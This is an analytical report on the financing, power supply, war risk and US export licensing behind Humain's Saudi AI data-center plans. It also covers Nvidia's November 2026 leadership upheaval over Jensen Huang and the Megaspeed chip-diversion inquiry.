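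Connecting a site to the grid takes much longer than the paperwork. In its brochure, the ministry promises investors land within two months of a request and a building permit two months after they submit a master plan. It offers temporary power within six months so that construction can start, but a full grid connection can take as long as 27 to 30 months. Elsewhere in the brochure, the ministry advertises 10 to 24 months to market, but the longer figure is the better guide for a large site because it explicitly includes the full connection. Large transformers account for part of the wait, since manufacturers build them to order and buyers around the world are competing for them.

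Chips can arrive much sooner than a new grid connection. According to EconoTimes, Humain's October 2026 plan scheduled the first chips for the same quarter and the last for the following summer. A company that ordered chips and a new grid connection on the same day could wait more than a year and a half for power after the chips arrived, while the chips lost value as newer ones came out. It therefore makes sense to secure the grid connection first and order chips later, as long as the chips are still available when the site is ready.

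The same lead times put pressure on the 2030 target. If a full connection takes 27 to 30 months, a site that needs one by the end of 2030 has to start the process between June and September 2028. That leaves Humain 18 to 21 months to choose the last of its sites, find tenants and apply for power. Sites where the grid company has already reserved capacity could start later.

### Loans, Aramco's cash and the banks

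Humain's two loans of November 8, 2026 reflect this order of work. The larger, of up to SAR 1.4 billion ($373 million), pays for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for as much as 1 GW of IT load. The other, of up to SAR 1.1 billion ($293 million), pays for about 25 MW of GPUs, a fortieth of that maximum.

The grid is also cheap compared with the chips. The power loan comes to about $370,000 per MW, against $11.7 million per MW for the GPU loan. A company can therefore prepare the grid for many sites at little cost and decide later which to fill with chips. Nexithon argues that the danger is slow demand, which would leave the state with idle grid capacity and Humain with a loan to repay from tenants it does not yet have.

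Both loans came from an agreement that Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund announced at Davos in January. SpaceDaily's *Press Release from Business Wire* (2026) describes the agreement as non-binding and worth up to $1.2 billion toward 250 MW of data centers. Even the full amount would have been only $4.8 million per MW, less than half the cost of the buildings. Arab News reports that the November loans are the first under the fund's program for AI data centers. Together they make up a little over half of the January amount. Humain and the fund have not disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has drawn.

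According to Nexithon, the fund's published lending conditions require a project to have at least 10 MW of IT load, be in a designated data-center hub, and have enough spare equipment to keep running during maintenance. Before the fund completes a loan, the developer must also have contracts, or be in advanced negotiations, with customers for at least half the capacity. Nebius's possible 50 MW at Oxagon is half of the first 100 MW there, so even a preliminary agreement may help the developer get a loan.

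The SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash from Aramco during 2026 is about four times the two loans combined. It probably also reassures lenders, because they can look to Humain's owners for repayment rather than to its few signed tenants.

Humain has less reason to expect steady funding from PIF, its original owner. Hancock quotes Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal, who says PIF has been "explicit that portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Humain therefore hopes to raise $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for new data centers, and Amin wants to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Davis points out that if Humain lists in 2029, public investors would be buying in halfway through construction, with most of the spending still to come.

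Banks will have to lend much of the rest, and how much of it they can manage depends on the plan's scale. Alvarez & Marsal's *Financing KSA's Data Center Build Out* (2026) describes two cases. In the smaller one, Saudi capacity grows from about 410 MW of IT load to 1 GW by 2030. (The official count is already 467 MW, perhaps because it includes more than IT load.) The growth would cost $7 billion to $9 billion, excluding computing equipment, and developers would borrow $3.5 billion to $7 billion. That borrowing is less than 1% of the SAR 3.4 trillion that Saudi banks have lent to the private sector.

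In the larger case, developers complete about half of the capacity they have announced and need up to $42 billion, including $32 billion of debt. Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) reports that this is probably more than Saudi banks would be willing to raise alone. Alvarez & Marsal's benchmark for buildings and their electrical and cooling plant is $11 million to $14 million per MW, so $42 billion would pay for 3 to 3.8 GW. The estimate therefore seems to leave out the chips, and developers could need to borrow much more.

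The $32 billion is only about 3.5% of the banks' private-sector loans, but the banks had already lent SAR 113 for every SAR 100 of deposits at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch published in TradeArabia. They have to borrow the difference, partly abroad. They must also hold capital against each loan in proportion to its risk. Project loans usually carry risk weights of 80% to 130%, according to Fitch figures reported by EnterpriseAM, so a move into large projects uses up capital quickly.

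Other analysts are less worried. Daniel Takieddine, who runs the brokerage Sky Links Capital, says in Argaam's *Saudi banks retain solid credit expansion buffer despite LDR gap* that every Saudi bank is below the central bank's loan-to-deposit limit of 90%. This probably doesn't contradict Fitch, because the central bank's ratio includes some long-term funding that a simple loan-to-deposit ratio leaves out. The banks have room to lend more under the rules partly because they borrow from investors.

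The pace of lending is a tighter limit. Credit growth slowed to 8% in March 2026 from earlier peaks of 16% and 18%, according to Arab News' *Deposit growth in Saudi banks supports lending, reduces need for bonds*. If the banks' SAR 3.4 trillion of loans grows by 8% a year, they add about $73 billion annually. Lending $32 billion over four years would take $8 billion of that each year, so one industry would get about a tenth of all new lending, and homebuyers, factories and the rest of Vision 2030 would compete for what was left. Foreign lenders could fill the gap, but S&P Global has warned that Saudi banks may find it harder to raise money abroad if foreign investors become more cautious.

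### What 3 GW would cost

Humain's target of 3 GW by 2030 would cost roughly $65 billion, judging by its own recent deals. The GPU loan provides $11.7 million per MW, and the Al-Saad building costs about $10 million per MW. For 3,000 MW, that comes to about $35 billion for chips and $30 billion for buildings.

Humain has secured about $3.3 billion, or 5% of the total, counting Aramco's cash and the full amount of both loans. At $21.7 million per MW, that is enough for about 150 MW. Humain would need roughly another $15 billion a year from 2027 through 2030.

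The building price is fairly reliable. The MIS contract and DataVolt's $1 billion for 100 MW give almost the same figure, and the international benchmark of $11 million to $14 million per MW is only slightly higher. The chip price is much less certain, because the loan may cover only part of the purchase. The communications ministry cites an investment of $130 billion for its own goal of 3 GW by 2030. That is $43 million per MW, twice the estimate above. The ministry is advertising an opportunity to investors and may include other things in its total, but a figure well above $65 billion is plausible if the loan covers only a fraction of the chips.

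Humain's earlier cost estimate looks too low for data centers with chips in them. In 2025, Amin put the cost of 6.6 GW at $77 billion, or $11.7 million per MW, which is about right for buildings alone. Either the estimate left out the chips or Humain expected its customers to pay for them.

Under the second possibility, Humain would save about $18 billion at the loan's rate if hyperscalers and other tenants supplied the chips for half of the 3 GW. But the $65 billion leaves out land, interest, staff, electricity, most of the work on the public grid, and replacement chips, which the first sites may need before the last ones open. The $3.3 billion excludes whatever PIF has already paid in and the computing assets that Aramco is contributing.

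Revenue from early sites could help pay for later ones, but some forecasts are hard to believe. ServerNews reports that the 250 MW venture with Together AI could bring in more than $5 billion in its first year. That is $20 million per MW, nearly the full $21.7 million cost of building and equipping each megawatt. The ministry's brochure puts the expected annual return on AI data centers at a more ordinary 16% to 20%.

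### The war

The war between the United States and Iran has made Gulf data centers look riskier to tenants, lenders and insurers. The drone strikes of March 2026 were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centers. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Hancock. ServerNews reports that Amazon's site in Bahrain came under attack again in late July, when it was already out of service. Iran also threatened to strike Stargate, a large AI data center under construction in the Emirates.

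There seems to be no public report of a strike on a data center in Saudi Arabia. Some of the country's sites are more exposed to attack than others. Dammam lies on the Gulf coast, across the water from Iran, while Riyadh is several hundred kilometers inland and Oxagon is on the opposite side of the country. Iran has drones and missiles that can reach all three, but greater distance gives air defenses more time to respond.

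Large AI sites are harder to protect by spreading their work across other locations. Amazon could move its customers to other regions because ordinary cloud software runs on small numbers of servers almost anywhere. Training a large model takes thousands of connected GPUs in one place, and an operator is unlikely to have a second set idle. At the cost worked out above, a single 100 MW site would also contain about $2.2 billion of property.

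The effect on insurance is harder to measure because insurers rarely publish what they charge for a particular site. Standard property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover, and lenders generally insist that borrowers insure whatever secures the loan. A war premium of 1% a year on a $2.2 billion site, for example, would cost $22 million. Electricity for the same site at full power would cost about $53 million a year, so even a modest premium could offset much of the savings from cheap Saudi energy.

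The war has not stopped construction or new contracts. Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timetable was on track. Since the March strikes, Humain has started work at Oxagon, appointed a contractor for its 6 GW campus and opened the Al-Saad tender. Amazon has kept its December date for its cloud region. These decisions are stronger evidence than Humain's assurance because they cost money. But contractors are paid whether or not the data centers fill up. Tenants have to commit for years, and Hancock expects them to be harder to sign under present conditions.

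### Delays before Huang's resignation

Several projects were behind schedule well before November 12, 2026. Humain began building in Riyadh and Dammam in 2025, with a target of 100 MW at each site and a launch planned for early 2026, according to RCR Wireless. By September 2026, Humain's Nvidia-based cloud was running on 1.1 MW. The two sites may hold other equipment, but nothing public suggests that their combined capacity is close to 200 MW.

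Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia* cites a New York Times report that uncertainty over Saudi access to American chips had held up the xAI agreement before Musk announced the project. Washington removed that obstacle for at least some of the chips when it allowed exports in November 2025. A year later the project's location was still not public, so chip licenses are unlikely to be the only cause of the delay.

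Most of the AI Zone had no public date either. By September 2026, Amazon and Humain had set a date only for the first stage, which will have enough power for only some of the accelerators Amazon announced in November 2025. Humain's financing was also slow. The National Infrastructure Fund took almost ten months to turn a framework for 250 MW into a GPU loan for 25 MW.

Amazon's cloud region is the main exception. Amazon said in 2024 that the region would open in 2026, and in September it still expected to meet that date. The region probably needs far fewer advanced GPUs than the AI sites and so depends less on American export licenses.

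## How the United States licenses chips for Saudi Arabia

Since late 2023, Nvidia has needed a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship its advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, the US government approved a first allowance for Humain, which probably covers the chips Humain has already ordered but not everything it plans to install in 2027.

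### How Saudi Arabia came under the rules

BIS sorts countries into groups and products into classes, and whether a sale needs a license depends on both. The most tightly controlled class of AI chips starts just below the performance of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. Every Nvidia chip in Humain's plans performs far above that level.

At first the chip controls applied mainly to China. In November 2023 BIS extended them to several other groups of countries, including D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The government drew up that list in the 1990s to control missile parts. Saudi Arabia needs licenses for AI chips because it is on the list, as are Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman.

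On the same date, the Bureau of Industry and Security added another license requirement for these chips, covering any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. In May 2026 exporters asked whether this still applied, and the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh would need its own license even if Humain already had one.

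In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Joe Biden's administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which required a license for the most advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country. AGBI's *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (2025) described three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan, could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries Washington considered threats were in the bottom tier. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier with most of the world and faced a cap on its chip imports.

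President Trump's administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia and Humain also announced their partnership on May 13. In *Trump’s AI Gamble Gulf Reshapes US Tech Strategy*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, credits the withdrawal with making that week's Gulf deals possible and estimates that they could involve more than a million chips.

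The withdrawal lifted the cap, but Saudi Arabia still needed licenses. BIS resumed enforcing the requirements in place before January 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Covington also notes that by July 2026 the government had not formally repealed or replaced the diffusion rule, and BIS had only told its officials not to enforce it. The worldwide requirement is still in the regulations, and BIS relied on it in July 2026 to keep controls on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS could probably do the same for other countries without writing a new rule.

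### One shipment, from application to inspection

Humain, for example, plans to install about 750 HGX B300 servers in Riyadh. The exporter normally applies for the export license, so the applicant would be Nvidia or the company that assembles the servers. Taiwanese factories make the chips, but US rules also cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

The application describes the goods and names everyone involved in the sale, including the purchaser, the company that will receive the servers and the end users. BIS estimates that filling it in takes 29.7 minutes on average, according to the paperwork section of its July 2026 rule on the Emirates, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

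The review takes much longer. Under an executive order from 1995, BIS shares applications with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees to cabinet level and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole procedure, not counting time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions, checking the buyer, or seeking assurances from the buyer's government. A large Saudi purchase could involve all three, so the 90-day limit is not much use for planning.

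Reviewers mainly want to know who will use the chips and whether they could end up somewhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave more detail about this for some less powerful chips bound for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Applicants under that policy must list customers who would use the chips over a network, and BIS and the other agencies decide each case individually. The policy does not apply to Saudi Arabia, but reviewers would probably ask Humain for at least as much information because its chips are more powerful.

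If the agencies approve the sale, they usually attach conditions. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued in November 2025, mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for Humain. Commerce added that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements, which suggests some details were not yet settled when it announced the approval.

The closest public precedent is Microsoft's 2024 investment of $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and follow American security standards. Mohammed Soliman, who supports the Gulf sales, wants the Commerce Department to publish its conditions for both companies. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), he argues that clear standards for site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted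 countries would give chipmakers and data-center operators the certainty they need to invest.

The controls still apply after the servers arrive in Riyadh. Humain would generally need new permission to send them to another country or transfer them to another company within Saudi Arabia. The exporter must keep its records for five years. BIS can conduct an end-use check, in which an official visits the site and compares the machines with the export papers. BIS has an export control officer in the neighboring United Arab Emirates.

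A visit can confirm that 750 servers are in the right building, but BIS needs customer records and usage logs to determine who has been using them. The reporting conditions presumably require Humain to supply some of these.

BIS can punish a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. BIS does not always need to prove that the company broke an export rule. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, warns that a company could be listed for training AI models for Chinese parties if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Humain buys most of its AI hardware from American companies, so a listing would hurt it far more than a fine.

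### Where an order can get stuck

The US Commerce Department announced its approval of Humain's first Nvidia order 190 days after the two companies announced their partnership. At one point in 2025, Humain had Saudi permission to import its 18,000 Blackwell chips but was still waiting for US approval, according to CairoScene's *Humain to Import 18,000 Nvidia AI Chips for New Data Centres*.

Part of the delay was political. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, blame infighting in Washington for holding up chips the administration had promised the Gulf. The deals were also vague. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted soon after Trump's tour that the administration had not disclosed crucial terms and perhaps had not settled them. BIS could hardly write license conditions before officials had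 agreed on what they wanted from the buyer.

The first chips arrived quickly. Amin announced a shipment, probably a small one, 40 days after Commerce approved the sales. But an exporter with a license may still have to wait for chips from the factory, for the buyer to meet the security conditions, or for a building with power. Soliman wants Washington to set a standard time between approval and delivery, because chips soon become outdated.

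### The 35,000-chip allowance

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. It said the approvals followed American AI partnership agreements with both countries. The United States and Saudi Arabia had concluded theirs during the crown prince's visit to Washington that week. Commerce did not describe its terms, and neither government seems to have published the full text. The Commerce statement does not suggest that the agreement exempts Saudi Arabia from licensing.

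The approval came a few hours after Humain announced its plan for 600,000 Nvidia chips, Hancock reported. The allowance is just under 6% of that number, but a larger share of the chips meant for Saudi Arabia, since some of the 600,000 are for American sites. If half were for Saudi Arabia, the allowance would cover about 12% of them.

At the power per chip in Humain's October 2026 plan, 35,000 chips need between 80 and 115 MW. That is enough for one large data center, and no more than 4% of the 3 GW that Humain wants by 2030. Soliman also considers the number modest, but he argues that the approval matters more as a precedent because it created a legal route for much larger sales. The precedent is limited, because Commerce has not publicly committed to approving a second allowance.

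The limit applies to computing power, not to the number of chips. Commerce's wording was "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) likewise described the limit in terms of equivalent computing power. Humain could therefore buy more than 35,000 weaker chips or fewer than 35,000 stronger ones. Commerce has not published how it converts other chips into GB300 equivalents. It may use total processing performance, the measure in its chip rules, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

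Commerce also referred to "advanced American semiconductors" in general, so chips from AMD and other US companies may count toward the same limit. If they do, every AMD chip that Humain imports under the allowance leaves less room for Nvidia's. Amin said that Humain had received full export control approvals, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*, but the approvals covered chips only up to the limit.

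#### How much Humain has used

Neither Commerce nor Humain has published how much of the allowance is left, and US law keeps most licensing information confidential. Humain's Nvidia cloud was running on about 470 GPUs in September 2026, a little over 1% of the allowance. Adding the 6,000 HGX B300s due from late 2026 would bring the total to about 18%. Adding the 18,000 GB300s as well would bring it to roughly 70%, but there is no public sign that they have arrived.

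Humain therefore had permission to import far more Blackwell chips than it seems to have installed by late 2026.

#### Whether Vera Rubin needs new licenses

The answer could be different in 2027, when Humain plans to install about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. EconoTimes reported the schedule without saying whether Humain had licenses for the chips, and Commerce does not mention Vera Rubin in its 2025 statement. A BIS license normally covers only the products in the application. Because Commerce set this limit in GB300 equivalents, it may have meant to allow for later models, but the exporter would probably still need a new or amended license.

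The allowance may also be too small. Humain's 18,000 GB300s and 6,000 HGX B300s would use about 24,000 of its 35,000-chip allowance, leaving room for about 11,000 more GB300s. Humain wants about 6,000 Vera Rubin chips for its own cloud. These would fit if Commerce counted each as one GB300, but Nvidia has advertised a Vera Rubin rack as having 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack. If Commerce counted the chips by performance at that ratio, 6,000 Vera Rubin chips would count as about 20,000 GB300s and put Humain about 9,000 over its limit.

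The other 15,000 or so Vera Rubin chips are for the unnamed American customer. They would count as roughly 50,000 GB300s, more than the entire allowance. If the customer owns the chips, its supplier might apply for a separate license in the customer's name. Humain's first approval took about six months. At that pace, an application at the start of December 2026 would leave just enough time to meet the customer's target date of June 2027.

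Humain could free some of the allowance by canceling or delaying the GB300s. Otherwise it will need another decision from the U.S. government in 2027. The plan with the nearest deadline also has the largest customer.

### What the Emirates got in July 2026

The United States relaxed its export rules for the UAE on July 10, 2026, but not for Saudi Arabia. BIS took the UAE out of two restricted groups, D:3 and the missile-technology group, and moved it into A:5, a group mostly of close American allies. The UAE was the first Arab country in that group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The change also made it easier to sell the country military equipment and satellites.

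Countries in A:5 can usually buy advanced chips without a license. BIS kept the license requirement for the Emirates, but exempted a list of approved recipients:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

To stay on the list, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Chinese-owned companies in the UAE still need a license.

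Saudi Arabia remains in group D and is not in A:5 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups. The exemptions apply only to chips for use in the Emirates, so they do not help an approved company that wants to build in Riyadh.

| Recipient | Site in the UAE | Site in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| The country's government agencies | No license | License |
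| Main national AI company | No license for G42 until April 6, 2027 | License; Humain has approval for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |
| Amazon, xAI and the six other listed US companies | No license | License |
| Other local companies | License, unless BIS adds them to the list | License |
| Companies with a Chinese parent | License | License |

Amazon and xAI are also two of the most important American partners in Humain's plans. Either can now bring Nvidia chips into Abu Dhabi without a BIS license but needs one to install the same chips in Riyadh. Cheap Saudi electricity may not make up for an uncertain wait of several months, especially for a company that already has a site in the Emirates. The change therefore put Saudi Arabia at a disadvantage four months before Huang resigned.

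Washington had reasons to treat the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently. In its rule, BIS cites the UAE's part in the war against Iran, its system for controlling sensitive exports, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. Saudi Arabia could try to make a similar case, but the same rule for Saudi government agencies would not cover Humain, because it is a state-owned company. BIS would have to list Humain by name, as it did with G42.

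Leber and his co-authors find it unclear what the United States received in return for the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family. A similar concession to Saudi Arabia would probably raise the same questions about what the United States and the president's family stood to gain.

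### The dispute over selling to the Gulf

The Trump administration argues that exporting chips keeps other countries dependent on American technology, because switching from Nvidia is costly and buyers need new chips every few years. Soliman adds that Gulf data centers give American cloud companies a base for serving Asia and Africa. He also thinks the United States needs computing capacity in partner countries to stay ahead of China.

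Buyers will need replacement chips, which gives Washington lasting influence because it can refuse to license the next generation if a buyer breaks the rules. That influence depends on the buyer having no good alternative and on Washington being willing to refuse. Refusal would be costly for American companies once they had signed long leases in the same buildings. *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, published in 2025 by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, predicted that the Gulf deals would shift the global balance of power in AI, but said it was "just not clear yet in whose favor."

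*Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports critics' objection that chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE strengthen governments with little regard for democratic values and growing economic, military and technological links to China and Russia. The practical fear is diversion, the transfer of chips to a user or country that the license does not allow.

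A GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne and uses liquid cooling, so it is hard to move unnoticed. The smaller HGX servers in Humain's cloud would be much easier to smuggle, which makes regular checks of the equipment more important. There seems to be no public evidence that Humain has diverted any chips.

Remote access is a harder problem because the chips stay where the license requires. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Riyadh over the internet and train a model on them. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped Chinese companies get around the controls.

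Until late 2026, the rules on using chips to train models for Chinese parties were narrow. BIS announced in May 2025 that a license might be necessary if a company knew, or had reason to know, that the chips would be used to train a model for a Chinese party for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under that policy, a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant would probably not have needed a license. A cloud company also can't easily know what a customer's model will eventually do. In November 2026, Washington moved to restrict China's indirect access, as AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported.

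Humain's license may already be stricter than the general rules. BIS can require a buyer to check its customers' owners, refuse certain nationalities or report how much computing each tenant uses. Because the conditions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Humain has promised any of this. Publishing the conditions would help answer the critics and let foreign tenants see what information Humain has to share with the U.S. government.

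The last major objection is that the United States needs the chips at home. Senate Democrats complained in 2025 that the Gulf deals would deprive American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here" (quoted by CEPA). This argument is weak for the approved sales, because 35,000 chips are a tiny share of the millions of data-center GPUs Nvidia sells each year. It would be stronger if Washington approved several hundred thousand chips during a shortage.

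Who uses the chips also matters, because American developers still get the computing power if Amazon or xAI rents or owns them. But Saudi authorities would control the site's electricity supply and access to it, and Iranian missiles could reach it. An export license can do little about either risk after the chips have arrived.

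## What happened at Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director on November 12, 2026, and the board gave him all three positions back eleven days later, on November 23. He still held them on December 6, so the December reports that call him Nvidia's chief are correct. US authorities are still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and may have passed some of them to China.

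### Two weeks of reports

On October 29, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was buying Nvidia chips. The two are not related. Its unnamed sources said US intelligence officials believed the Chinese government had recruited her to spy on him and possibly to influence policy. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) traces the reports in order and notes that NPR had not independently confirmed them.

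The Times then reported on November 6 that intelligence officials had concluded that China's top spy agency recruited her. At about the same time, Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, led by independent directors with outside lawyers. The board also expressed confidence in him, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to step down* (2026).

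On Sunday, November 8, Huang admitted in an email to Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and promised to cooperate with the inquiry. President Trump defended him the same day, saying Huang had told him he did not know the woman was a spy.

The board's confidence in Huang lasted only a few days. On November 11, the Times reported that he had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Nvidia's shares dropped sharply. The board met that day to consider removing him, according to Reuters, which cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The new report may have mattered more to the directors than its smaller headlines suggest, because a board can judge a chief executive's relationship with a subordinate itself, while only the government could establish whether Alice Huang was a spy.

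### The resignation

Nvidia announced Huang's departure on November 12 without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. Harvey Jones, a director who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. Nvidia said it would look for a permanent chief executive inside and outside the company.

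Jones also said the board expected "operations, customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption". This was the most useful sentence in the announcement for a buyer such as Humain, although it was a general assurance that did not mention any specific customer.

Nvidia's shares fell by more than 10% before the market opened that morning, a paper loss of over $400 billion for a company worth about $4 trillion. Few shares trade that early, so the fall is better evidence of investors' alarm than of what Nvidia was worth without Huang.

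They had some reason to be alarmed. Stephen Witt, who wrote a book about Nvidia, told NPR that Huang had run the company for 33 years and had no obvious successor. In a mid-October interview, Huang said he hoped the next chief executive already worked at Nvidia, but also talked about staying another 20 years. He had invested much of Nvidia's cash in cloud companies, suppliers and AI laboratories, many of which buy its chips or help make them. Reuters wrote that his exit could disrupt that whole network.

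After resigning, Huang remained Nvidia's fourth-largest investor, with about 3.6% of the shares, worth roughly $144 billion at the same valuation.

### How Huang came back

By November 16, more than 158,000 people had signed an open letter asking the board to reinstate Jensen Huang, according to Arab News' *Musk, tech leaders back Jensen Huang* (2026). Elon Musk, who signed the letter, is not a neutral observer, because xAI buys Nvidia's chips and plans to use them in Humain's largest project with a named tenant.

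The board was not persuaded at first. Jones said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) dates this remark to only days before the reversal.

President Trump then intervened, writing on his social network on Sunday, November 22, that reinstating Huang would be best for both Nvidia and the country. The next day, within hours of the post, Nvidia announced the unanimous vote to reinstate him (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The White House communications director said that Trump was "totally involved" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*).

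Huang later told members of Congress that Vice President JD Vance had called him after he stepped down and offered to assure the board that Huang had not broken the law and that his return posed no national security risk. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who questioned Huang, said Vance also called the board and urged it to take Huang back.

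Nvidia said in its November 23 announcement that the board was satisfied with Huang's candor and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no security risk. The board did not wait for its own investigation to finish, but Nvidia said the investigation would be completed.

The government's assurance is weaker evidence than it sounds. It came from an administration whose president was publicly asking for Huang's return, and Huang testified that he did not know what Vance had based his assessment on. The FBI was still looking into Alice Huang's alleged links to the Chinese government. Trump said Nvidia should keep investigating whether it had complied with export controls.

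The upheaval led to some changes in how Nvidia is run. Jones remains chair, so Huang now answers to a board with its own leader. Kress is again only chief financial officer. A new board committee, made up entirely of independent directors, oversees export controls and national security risks. Nvidia has also added a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. The compliance officer is to report to a board committee, which should make it harder for the chief executive to overrule decisions about doubtful customers.

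### Confirmed, reported and denied

Much of the story still rests on officials whom newspapers did not name.

| Claim | Basis | Dispute or denial |
|---|---|---|
| Huang had an affair with Alice Huang | Huang acknowledged it to the Senate | None |
| He had an affair with an executive who reported to him | New York Times report | Nvidia's announcements of his resignation and return do not mention it |
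| Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang | Unnamed US officials, through the New York Times and other outlets | Beijing calls it baseless; the Justice Department had reached no conclusion in November |
| Huang knew or suspected this | No public evidence | Huang denied it under oath |
| Huang told Nvidia executives that the relationship was only about business | News reports in mid-November | Unresolved; the board later said it was satisfied with his candor |
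| Senior Trump administration officials knew of the spying allegations well before the public did | New York Times report | Unresolved |

The allegation that Alice Huang is a spy is the hardest to assess. Reuters wrote that US authorities "have concluded" that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was one, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Both accounts can be true, because intelligence agencies judge what is likely, often from sources they cannot reveal, while the Justice Department must consider what it could prove in court. It is too early to say more than that US officials suspect her.

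Huang says that the government never gave him a defensive briefing, in which officials warn a person that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. If the Times is right about how early officials knew, they may have left Nvidia's chief executive in contact with a suspected spy without telling him. Huang met her as recently as May 2026, while accompanying Trump on a trip to Beijing, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said 'I don't know' 122 times* (2026).

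On November 13, US officials said Trump was not expected to raise the Alice Huang case with President Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen the following week, according to AsiaOne's *Trump not expected to raise Alice Huang case with China's Xi* (2026).

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on November 30 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but this statement does not clear Megaspeed.

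### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner. These partners fill data centers with Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power, and Nvidia recognizes them as reliable suppliers. AsiaOne describes the status as coveted because it brought priority access to chips. When Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, that access is very valuable, both to the partner and to anyone hoping to obtain chips through it.

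Megaspeed may not have bought directly from Nvidia. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems and sell the systems. Nvidia can therefore check the final buyer before a sale, but another company may deliver the machines.

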